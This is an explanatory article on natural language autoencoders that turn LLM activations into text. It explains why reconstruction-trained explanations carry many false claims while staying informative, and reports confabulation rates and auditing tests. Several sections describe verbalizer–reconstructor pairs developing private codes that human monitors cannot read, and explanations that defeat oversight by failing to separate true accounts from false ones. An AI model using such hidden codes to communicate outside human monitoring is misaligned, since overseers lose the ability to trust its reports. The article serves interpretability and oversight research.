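# Why informative explanations can still contain many false claims

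## What it means for an explanation to be informative, true and faithful

Large language models produce text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and people cannot tell what a model is doing by looking at those numbers. Researchers and users therefore rely on explanations in ordinary language, which justify a model's answer, set out the steps towards it or describe the model's internal state. These explanations help people decide whether to trust an answer and help developers look for faults before releasing a model. How much a reader can work out from an explanation is separate from how many of its statements are true.

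An explanation can be informative even when it contains a false claim. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a case from the AI company Anthropic. They ran the model Claude Opus 4.6 on a passage about Korean historical records and used a second model to put its internal state into English. The explanation included the claim that the passage refers to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of Korea's Joseon dynasty, which the passage never mentions. Someone who had only the explanation would still gather from the false name that the passage concerns Korea and its old state archives, and could probably pick it out from a set of unrelated texts.

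### Claims and support

A *claim* is one statement in an explanation that a judge can mark true or false on its own. Sentences are too coarse a unit for this, because a single sentence often mixes correct and incorrect details. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with the problem by splitting model-written biographies into short statements with one piece of information each and checking every statement against Wikipedia. For a text *y* that breaks into the set of claims *A*, and a source *C*, the score is:

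score(*y*) = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*)

The score measures support from a source that users have reason to trust, not truth in general. Using it means assuming that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims count equally and that the source does not contradict itself.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to descriptions of a model's internal state, using the text the model was reading as the source. A claim is *supported* when that text states or entails it, *contradicted* when the text is incompatible with it, and *unsupported* in all other cases. Support is the usual but imperfect stand-in for truth in this research. For example, it is true that the Joseon annals run to 1,893 volumes, but the Korean passage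 might well not support that claim.

An explanation can also have a high share of supported claims without being useful. Min and colleagues point out that their score does not account for what a text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the extreme case of the statement that the model is processing text, which is true of every internal state a language model can have. Denamganaï measures the informativeness of a claim *c* as −log μ(*c*), where μ(*c*) is the share of internal states for which the claim is true. A claim that is true of every state scores zero, and one that is true of one state in a thousand scores about 6.9 with natural logarithms.

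That measure considers only a claim's literal content. The name of the Korean annals was literally false, but it was still informative because the reader got the topic from what the name brings to mind. To capture this, the definition has to include the reader.

### Sufficiency and the receiver

The *receiver* is the person or model that reads an explanation and tries to recover something from it. An explanation is *sufficient* when it contains enough for a given receiver to recover the target, which may be an answer or some part of a model's internal state. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why the receiver must be specified, using the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. In classical information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because a receiver with unlimited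 computation could decrypt them. A reader with ordinary computing power can learn almost nothing from them.

Xu and colleagues therefore fix in advance a set *V* of prediction rules that the receiver can use. Let *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*) be the smallest average prediction error, in log loss, that any rule in *V* achieves when it predicts the target *Y* from the text *X*. Let *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | ∅) be the smallest average error without any text. The usable information is the difference:

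*I<sub>V</sub>*(*X* → *Y*) = *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | ∅) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*)

A different *V* can give a different result for the same text and target, but truth doesn't depend on *V*. Whether the Korean passage mentions the annals, for example, doesn't depend on who is asking.

The result also depends on the choice of target. Lek and colleagues give the example "Alice lent Bob a book." If an explanation mentions only the loan of a book, a receiver can recover the topic but not the lender. To test usefulness, they give an independent model the explanation and a question, but not the source text.

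Independence matters because a writer and a receiver that learn together can develop their own conventions. Suppose a writer used the name of the Korean annals for every text about French tax law, and the receiver had learned this convention. The receiver would recover the topic every time, but the name would mislead an outside reader. False wording that works as a signal only within the pair is a *private code*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the limiting case, an invented language that the receiver can decode but no human can read.

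### Faithfulness and confabulation

An explanation is *faithful* when it correctly describes the process that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They describe a hypothetical system that explains a model's answers with a heat-map, which highlights the input words that supposedly mattered most. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. The heat-maps are useful even though what they convey about the model's reasoning is false by design.

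Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes. In practice, an explanation needs to be faithful enough for a given use. They further conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. In one common test, which Sun (2026) describes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, they insert a word into the input. If the word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the word.

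*Confabulation* is an older term, from the study of memory disorders. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, extends it to everyday life, where people confabulate when they sincerely offer an explanation that the relevant evidence does not support. Bortolotti's example builds on a well-known experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings, tended to take the rightmost pair and then cited qualities such as colour or softness. Two imagined shoppers, Sylvia and Roberto, both say they took the brightest pair. Sylvia did choose for that reason, so her account of her choice is correct even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose his pair because of its position and came up with the brightness afterwards, so he is wrong about both the stockings and the cause of his choice.

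Researchers disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on theories of memory, argues that it does not, because the same faulty process can produce a truth by accident. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the term only for fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model's answer to a medical question varies with the random seed. A simpler definition for explanations of a model's internal state, close to the one Lek and colleagues use, is that a confabulation is a fluent claim that the source does not support. A judge can apply this definition using only the source and the explanation, without a theory of why the claim arose.

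### Three settings

A *rationale* is a passage that a person or a model selects or writes to justify an answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for rationales, treats them as snippets of the input that are enough for a prediction, though they need not include all the evidence. The basic test of sufficiency is whether the receiver recovers the answer from the rationale alone. A test of comprehensiveness removes the rationale from the input and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. A snippet copied from the input cannot misquote it, but a free-text rationale carries more risk because it can contain information from outside the input. Some systems also write the rationale only after they have fixed the answer, so the rationale cannot have caused it.

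A *chain of thought*, or *trace*, is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Sun notes that researchers introduced the technique mainly to improve results on problems that take several steps. The usual score is whether the final answer is right. A trace is *valid* when every step follows from the problem, a stricter condition that this score does not check. The score also does not measure whether the answer depends on the trace. The model still has access to the original problem when it writes the answer, so the answer can depend on something in the problem that never appears in the trace.

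Automated descriptions of model internals come in two main forms. One is a short label for a neuron, a single unit in the network that responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. A person or a model studies the inputs with the strongest responses and writes down what they have in common, and the score reflects how well the label predicts the neuron's firing pattern on other text. The other form describes an *activation*, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word). The explanation of the Korean passage came from a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a pair of models that learn together. Its *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and its *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. The score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

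FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect recovery. Denamganaï stresses that the verbalizer learns to write for the reconstructor during training, but when it is used, a human reads what it writes.

### Three questions about one claim

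None of these scores counts true claims directly, and "true" can mean several things. Denamganaï separates truths about the input, truths determined by the internal state and truths about the whole computation. To see how they differ, suppose a model reads the hotel review "We waited an hour at the desk, but the room was clean and had a view of the lake", and labels it positive. The activation under study represents the lake view, wrongly represents the hotel as Swiss and has lost the length of the wait. Suppose also that the word "clean" made the label positive rather than negative.

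| Claim in the explanation | True of the source? | True of the internal state? | Describes the computation behind the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The room has a view of the lake." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The guest waited an hour." | Yes | No | No |
| "The hotel is in Switzerland." | No | Yes, as a mistaken belief | No |
| "The word 'clean' decided the label." | The review cannot settle this | The activation alone may not settle this | Yes |
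| "The guest praised the breakfast." | No | No | No |

In practice, a reader can confidently fill in only the column about the source. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that invented details are easy to catch against the original text, while false claims about a model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. The answers in the other columns can't be inferred from the answers in one. An activation need not keep every detail of its input, so a claim can be true of the review but false of the state, as with the hour's wait.

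Šekrst and Geld make a related distinction between parts of a single explanation. Their example explanation says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words *identifies* the state, and a receiver may need nothing else to recover it. The added comment *characterizes* what the state does, and confirming it requires altering the state and observing the model's behaviour.

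An explanation can contain only true statements and still omit what caused the answer. Suppose a user asks whether Rome or New York is further north and adds that it is surely Rome. The model writes that Rome is at about 41.9 degrees north and New York at about 40.7, and concludes that Rome is further north. Every statement is true, the reasoning is valid and the answer is right. Now suppose the same model answers "New York" whenever the user leaves out the opinion. Then the user's opinion changed the answer, but the explanation does not mention it.

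The reverse also happens. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA and found explanations in which the user was "really" a native speaker of Russian. Nothing in the prompt established that, so a judge who saw only the prompt would have to count the claim as a confabulation. Yet it appears to have been an accurate report of how the model represented the user, much like Sylvia's sincere mistake about the stockings. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, but the explanations led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their responses remained in the original language. Training on these examples would teach a model to guess a user's "real" native language.

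## Why a reconstruction reward does not penalise false claims

During training, Anthropic rewards an NLA's explanations only for how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from them, and does not compare them with the text the model was processing. A false claim is therefore penalised only if it makes the reconstruction worse, which depends on how the receiver has learned to interpret explanations.

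### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run a frozen target model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. They rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Its prompt is always the same, except that the activation replaces one word. It outputs an explanation made up of a few short snippets of text. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It receives the explanation but not the original text, and outputs a vector.

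Plain copies of the target model cannot do this, because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore give both copies a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to there. They ask Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, and invite it to include specific examples from the text. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

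The two models then train together, and each round has four steps:

1. The verbalizer writes explanations *z* for a batch of activations *h*.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a guess *ĥ*(*z*).
3. The reconstructor's weights move a little in the direction that reduces the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖², as in ordinary regression.
4. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with the reward −‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖². In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and those that score above the group's average become more likely.

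A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty also lowers the verbalizer's score as its word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The researchers' finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, joint training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

The reward is a single number for a whole explanation. When an explanation scores well, training makes all its sentences more likely, including any false ones. If a sentence makes no difference to the reconstruction, the increases and decreases in its likelihood cancel out over many samples, so training neither favours the sentence nor removes it.

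### What the reward depends on

Lek and colleagues work out the best score that any reconstructor could achieve with a given verbalizer. Let *H* be the activation and *u* the reconstructor's guess, both of length 1. Expanding the square gives:

‖*H* − *u*‖² = 2 − 2 *H*·*u*

The verbalizer may write the same text *z* for more than one activation. Let μ(*z*) = E[*H* | *z*] be the average of those activations, weighted by how often each of them leads to *z*. The average loss is then 2 − 2 μ(*z*)·*u*, which is smallest when *u* points in the same direction as μ(*z*):

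lowest average loss = 2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖

The length of μ(*z*) is 1 when the text picks out a single activation, and it shrinks when the text covers activations that point in different directions. The formula doesn't include what the words mean in English. The words affect the loss only by determining which activations share a text. Two verbalizers that sort the activations into the same groups therefore get the same loss, even if one labels the groups truthfully and the other falsely.

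A reconstruction reward can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of four equally likely activations that point east, west, north and south. The true explanation "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, so the loss stays at 2, the same as with no explanation. This problem led them to design a different reward, Flow-NLA. Their result assumes that the verbalizer stays fixed while the reconstructor becomes optimal, which real training only approximates.

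### Mike, Anna and their pets

A small example shows how true and false claims affect the loss. Suppose a model reads about someone with a pet, and its activation encodes both the person's name, Mike or Anna, and the pet, a dog or a cat. The four combinations are equally likely, and their activations have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. If a text picks out one activation, the average is that activation, so it has length 1 and the loss is 0. If the text narrows the possibilities to two, their average has length 0.707 and the loss is 2 − 1.414 = 0.586. If all four remain possible, their average has length 0.5 and the loss is 1.

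The table compares a trained receiver, which has adapted to the verbalizer, with a fixed reader of ordinary English, which makes its best guess from the literal meaning of each text.

| What the verbalizer writes | Loss with a trained receiver | Loss with a fixed reader of English |
|---|---|---|
| True name, true pet | 0 | 0 |
| The other name every time, true pet | 0 | 2 |
| True name, true pet and the same false sentence every time | 0 | 0 |
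| A name at random, true pet | 0.586 | 1 |
| True pet only | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Nothing useful | 1 | 1 |

With the names swapped, the verbalizer writes "Anna has a dog" whenever Mike has a dog. The trained receiver has learned to output the activation for Mike's dog in response to that sentence, so the loss is 0. The fixed reader outputs the activation for Anna's dog, which is perpendicular to the right one, so the loss is 2. There are 24 ways to pair the four sentences with the four activations. With a trained receiver, the loss is 0 for every pairing, but only one pairing makes all four sentences true. *Educating Text Autoencoders* similarly shows that systems working in the opposite direction, from a sentence to a vector and back, can learn an arbitrary mapping between sentences and vectors if they have enough capacity.

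The constant false sentence might be "The passage comes from a Norwegian newspaper". Although it does not help tell the four activations apart, it does not interfere with the sentences that do, so it does not lower the reward with either receiver.

Guessing the name matters more in practice, because an activation may not contain every detail of the text. With a trained receiver, a random name gives the same reconstruction error as no name, because the receiver has learned that the name carries no information and relies on the pet. A verbalizer that cannot recover the owner from the activation can therefore invent one without increasing the error. With a fixed reader, inventing a name would increase the error. Half the guesses would have an error of 0 and half an error of 2, for an average of 1, compared with 0.586 for leaving the name out.

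These results do not depend on the guess having length 1. If the receiver may also shorten its guess, the lowest loss becomes 1 − ‖μ(*z*)‖². The true and swapped versions still give a loss of 0, the pet alone gives 0.5 and a useless text gives 0.75.

### Three ways a false claim survives

A false claim can survive under a reconstruction reward in three ways. The receiver may ignore it, so the reconstruction does not depend on it. It may stand in for something true and help the receiver through associations that other readers share. Or it may be part of a private code and help the receiver through a convention that only the trained pair knows.

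The reconstructor ignores some claims, such as the Norwegian newspaper and the random name. Real explanations may contain many claims like these. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a post about NLAs for open models, suggests that the last of an explanation's three paragraphs matters most, because it describes the token at which the researchers took the activation. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports supporting evidence from earlier tests, in which removing the last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. False claims in the first two paragraphs would then barely lower the reward.

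An explanation can name a typical instance in place of a general theme. Suppose that 90 per cent of an activation's squared length encodes "dog" and 10 per cent encodes one of ten equally likely breeds, all in perpendicular directions, and that the verbalizer writes "labrador" for every dog. A trained receiver learns to read "labrador" as "dog", so the false breed produces no more error than the general term would. A fixed reader that takes the word literally also penalises a wrong breed only lightly. The reconstruction error is 0.2 for the wrong breed, about 0.09 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". If cats are equally common and have activations of the same form, leaving out the animal altogether gives an error of about 0.65, so a false "labrador" scores much better than omitting the animal.

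The name of the Korean annals looks like a claim of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues publish one example of the texts and summaries they used for the warm start, a passage about a political purge that breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". A verbalizer trained on pairs like this could learn to mention the annals whenever an activation indicates Joseon history. This is a guess about one case, but it shows how a detail that was true in training can become a false claim about another text.

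The swapped names are a private code. The reconstruction depends heavily on the name, so deleting it would raise the loss from 0 to 0.586, the same as deleting a true name. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a claim is true from how much the reconstruction depends on it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) distinguishes four cases, according to whether a claim is true and whether the reconstruction depends on it. To recognize a private code, a researcher needs to find false wording that the reconstruction depends on, then check that an independently trained receiver cannot use it. Without that last check, the researcher could mistake a stand-in such as "labrador" for a private code.

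### The same gap in a chain of thought

Models trained to reason often get an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for a trace *z* on a question *x* is the probability that the model answers correctly given *x* and *z*. As with reconstruction, the content of *z* affects the reward only through its effect on the result.

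Suppose a shirt costs 40 euros and a shop takes off 25 per cent, then another 20 per cent of the reduced price. The price falls to 30 euros and then to 24. A model might instead write that 25 per cent of 40 is 12, which leaves 28, and that 20 per cent of 28 is 4, which leaves 24. Both discounts are miscalculated, but the errors cancel, so the trace earns the full reward and training makes both false steps more likely.

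False steps can remain in a trace in the same three ways. The model may work out the answer without using the false step. A wrong rule may give the right result on the training questions, as when the rule is that squaring a number doubles it and the number is 2. In principle, the wording could also become a signal that only the model can use.

An outcome reward leaves more room for ignored claims than a reconstruction reward does. The reconstructor receives only the explanation, so at least some of the explanation has to be informative, whereas the model that writes the final answer can also use the question. In a review of experiments on chains of thought, Šekrst and Geld note that the answer often stays the same when researchers cut the trace short or insert errors. They think people make the same mistake with traces and NLA explanations, assuming that a fluent account of the process is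 accurate even though the test it passed does not require accuracy.

### Rebuilding one target or choosing between accounts

Denamganaï traces the problem to a difference between two games, both descended from the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. In a signalling game, a speaker observes something and sends a message, and a listener acts on the message. Both win if the action fits what the speaker observed. Two lanterns in a tower can mean that soldiers are coming by sea or by land, and either convention works as long as the players share it. On Lewis's account, a signal's meaning is just the convention the players settle into.

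By that standard, the verbalizer that swaps the names is not lying to its receiver, because "Anna" means Mike in the language they share. The claim becomes false when a human reads it as English.

NLA training is a game of rebuilding. The speaker describes one target *s*, the listener produces a copy from the message *z*, and the pair tries to make the average distance between the two as small as possible:

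average loss = E[distance(*s*, listener's copy from *z*)]

No other candidate appears in the formula. Oversight, in which a person uses the explanation to find out what is true of the model, is a game of choosing. The listener scores several rival accounts and succeeds if the true account gets the highest score. A training loss for such a game would compare them directly:

loss = max(0, γ − score of the true account + highest score of a false account)

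Here γ is the margin by which the true account must win. A yes-or-no question also fits this form, because asking whether a claim is true means choosing between the claim and its negation.

When the verbalizer swaps the names in the Mike and Anna example, the trained receiver still reconstructs every activation perfectly. But a human monitor choosing between "the owner is Mike" and "the owner is Anna" is wrong every time. If the verbalizer mentions only the pet, the monitor is right half the time, so for this question, an explanation that leaves the name out is better than the one that gives perfect reconstruction.

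Denamganaï adds two reasons why the choosing game is harder. First, the verbalizer has no information about which false accounts the monitor will have to reject, so it cannot take them into account when writing. Second, a single activation has many true accounts, ranging from precise to empty, and one account can be true of many activations. An account of a different activation may therefore also be true of this one, so the ability to match an explanation to its activation does not measure truth.

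Private codes are not needed for the gap to appear. Two accounts that differ in one word are almost the same text, and a reconstructor that responds smoothly to wording will turn them into almost the same vector. Denamganaï makes this precise in a conjecture. Suppose that a change to a share *w* of the wording can turn the reconstruction by an angle of at most *L* × *w*, and that the scores vary between conversations with random noise of size σ. The chance of ranking a true account above a false one is then at most:

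1/2 + *C* *L* *w* / (σ√(2π))

*C* is a constant that depends on the geometry. As *w* shrinks, the limit approaches 1/2, which is chance. Different activations usually produce texts that differ in many places, so the receiver can still tell them apart. Results from a test of one released NLA fitted this pattern. Matching explanations to activations was perfect, but choosing between accounts that differed in one claim was near chance.

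In its strongest form, the conjecture says that reconstruction training almost never produces explanations that separate true accounts from false ones. Denamganaï thinks this form is probably wrong, because truth and reconstruction can coincide. They do for the owner's name in the Mike and Anna example, if the receiver is a fixed reader of English.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental for claims about what a state does, such as the comment about softening bad news in their example. If the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" are enough for the reconstructor, deleting the comment does not change the score. Replacing it with a false comment, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new wording moves the reconstructed vector. The score ranks the three versions by how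 close their reconstructions come to the activation, regardless of whether they explain the state correctly, wrongly or not at all.

They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal feature associated with Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation that the model reached Austin by way of Texas would have failed this test if the answer had not changed as predicted.

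The Texas state could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Suppose for simplicity that the reconstructor recovers only what these descriptions have in common. Both then get the same score, but only the first includes information about how Texas enters the computation. Šekrst and Geld compare reconstruction to a police line-up, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick out the right person and still be wrong about what the suspect did.

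Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always chose an even number. They then edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, turned both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then chose odd numbers much more often. This shows that the wording about rewards affected the reconstruction enough to change the model's behaviour.

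Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows that the word refers to a state that matters, but not what that state is. It could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of output, and each of these might respond to the same edit. The reply is sound, but the experiment narrows their conclusion by showing that the reconstruction can depend on a comment about what a state does. The score still cannot separate a correct comment from a wrong one that leads to the same vector. Šekrst and Geld suggest a check based on the same method, in which researchers edit the comment and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, the score gives the comment no support. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the comment implies.

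### Whether truth is the cheapest code

The swapped names would have lowered the reward if the receiver had not adapted to them. Three features of a real NLA could prevent this adaptation: the reconstructor starts out able to read ordinary English, the explanation has limited space, and the KL penalty discourages odd uses of words. A true description might then be the easiest way to get a good reconstruction.

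The example supports part of this argument. Suppose that the verbalizer always gives the true pet but swaps the names in a share *p* of cases, and that the receiver adapts to this. The lowest loss is:

2 − 2√((1 − *p*)² + *p*²)

The loss is 0 when the names are always true, 0.19 when one in ten is wrong, 0.586 when half are wrong and 0 again when all are wrong. A truthful pair loses reward when it starts to swap names, so the code in which every name is swapped is hard to reach, but a pair already using that code also loses reward when it starts to use the true names. Which convention the pair settles on therefore depends on where it starts, and a receiver that reads English protects a fact only if the verbalizer gets it right more than half the time at the start.

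The KL penalty has a similar limitation, because it favours similarity to the warm start whether or not the warm start was accurate. Writing a word every time incurs a penalty of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the warm-started verbalizer gave to that word. If it gave the true name, "Mike", 90 per cent and the false name, "Anna", 10 per cent, the penalties are 0.11 for "Mike" and 2.3 for "Anna". If it gave each name 50 per cent, both penalties are 0.69. If it included some name in 99 per cent of its explanations, the penalty for always leaving the name out is 4.6, far more than for guessing.

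The warm start may itself encourage guessing. Claude could quote from the passage because it had the whole text when it wrote the summaries. The verbalizer has only a single activation, which may lack many details. By imitating the summaries, it learns to include names and quotations even when it has no reliable source for them.

A length limit does discourage sentences that carry no information about the activation. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start of an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The verbalizer learned to end its explanations that way, but joint training eliminated the sentence in fewer than 100 rounds. They attribute this to the limit of 150 tokens, since the sentence took up space that the verbalizer could use for information that varied with the activation. In another run, they had Claude work a love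 of Carthage into the summaries, and after 200 rounds only 0.6 per cent of explanations still mentioned the city. The Claude NLAs have a looser limit of just under 500 tokens.

However, limited space does not favour a true name over an equally useful false one of the same length. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA with ordinary summaries and all three safeguards in place. The share of its claims that a judge model rated as true of the text fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training. They also trained an NLA on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Only 0.7 per cent of that NLA's claims were true, but it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one.

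The false start tests fairly directly whether the starting point decides the outcome, and the result was as expected from the example. The meanings were not cleanly swapped, because the false summaries still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, and much of the reconstruction may have depended on that word. Training also raised the share of true claims slightly, from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent, so there may be some pressure towards truth. The experiment used one fairly small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, but larger NLAs did not become more truthful with training either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, although they had thought further training might reduce it, since deleting true claims hurt their reconstructions more than deleting false ones did. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open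 models, false claims became more common as the FVE rose.

The safeguards are better at keeping explanations readable. In early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text while the FVE went up. This did not happen with the warm start and the KL penalty. They also paraphrased finished explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only a little. This is evidence against a code hidden in odd spellings or bullet order, but it cannot rule out swapped names. "Anna has a dog" is still about Anna after a paraphrase or a translation, and a receiver that has learned to read "Anna" as Mike could still recover the right activation. Dingeto found private codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic data, even though training began with correct descriptions.

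## How many claims in activation explanations are false

A reconstruction reward leaves room for false claims, but the theory does not predict how many. Several teams have counted the false claims in explanations from finished NLAs and found many. Some also measured how much a reader can work out from the same explanations, and this was high too.

### Checking claims against the source

To audit an explanation, researchers split it into claims, as Min and colleagues did with biographies, and have a judge, usually another language model, check each one against the text that the target model had processed up to that point. Lek and colleagues used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had to quote the exact words in the source that supported or contradicted a claim. It skipped predictions about how the text would continue and claims about hidden computation. The main score is:

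confabulation rate = (unsupported claims + contradicted claims) / (all claims that the judge assessed)

One source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then also offered Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, all of which are wrong. Someone who read only the explanation would still learn that the text has just revealed a person's real name, which is most of what the text is about.

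A separate judge, which does not see the source, measures how much a reader can recover from the explanations. In twelve classification tasks, with 112 texts each, it identifies properties such as the topic, the tense or whether a certain name appears. For 500 documents, it picks the true continuation from ten candidates. For 248 conversations, it predicts whether the target model answered, refused or asked for clarification, and the score weights these three outcomes equally. The table shows the results, in per cent, for four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

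| Target model | Classification | Continuation | Model's response | Confabulation rate | Share of the explanation's text in confabulated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The Qwen NLA shows the gap most clearly. The text supported fewer than one in thirteen of its claims, yet the judge picked the right continuation 98% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The topic, style and last few words are probably enough to rule out most wrong continuations, and an explanation can convey all of these while getting names and quotations wrong.

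Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which knowing the topic doesn't help. They assembled 658 pairs of similar texts and wrote a question for each pair that the two texts answer differently, such as who lent a book to whom. Without an explanation, the judge was at chance. In their own training runs, the right explanation raised the judge's log-probability for the correct answer by 0.19 to 0.29 after the warm start and by 0.31 to 0.49 later in training. This raised the typical probability from 50 per cent to between 60 and 67 per cent, and later to between 68 and 82 per cent. The explanations carried more information about particular texts as training went on, though far less reliably than the continuation scores suggest.

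### What a good recovery score shows

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five recovery tests on NLAs for three Claude models. In one test, the target model reads about thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each, and a reader of the explanation must work out whether the square marks the right answers. Scores rose on all five tests during joint training, but some gains were small. For example, classification for the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83 to 86 per cent. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to usefulness when the target models differ.

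A model with the full text would do well on all five tests, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The scores show that explanations can recover facts about the text from the activation, but not that they reveal anything hidden. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem in two earlier methods for putting activations into words. On six sets of factual questions, the better method averaged 64 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, and so did the same model when it received only the input text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better, by 68 per cent to 61.

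Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for facts that the target model registers but cannot readily report. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period of a piece of historical prose and the native language of a student writing in English, and removed documents that gave the answer away. They then asked the small open model Qwen3-8B the question in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations from that document. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording.

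This is better evidence that explanations can add something, because the same model did worse when given the original text. But the facts were in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the documents alone than Qwen3-8B was with either the documents or the explanations. So an auditor whose own model is much stronger than the target may not need an NLA for questions like these.

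### A training bug behind an unsupported claim

Researchers can use an explanation even when they cannot take it at face value. An early Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, it replied in Russian to an English-speaking user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", which suggested that the word was not the trigger, though it seemed an obvious one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

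They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations named each language. In every transcript, the explanations named the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, whereas an NLA that named languages at random would have produced a mixture.

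These early and persistent mentions led the team to suspect that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated responses, and they later found such examples. A new training run without them would test the cause more directly, but the search could easily have found none, so its success justifies a good deal of confidence in such a specific prediction.

The researchers treated the statement about the user as a clue, so their reasoning did not require it to be true. They checked it by changing a word, comparing languages and searching the data, and would have lost only some time if they had found nothing.

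### An auditing game

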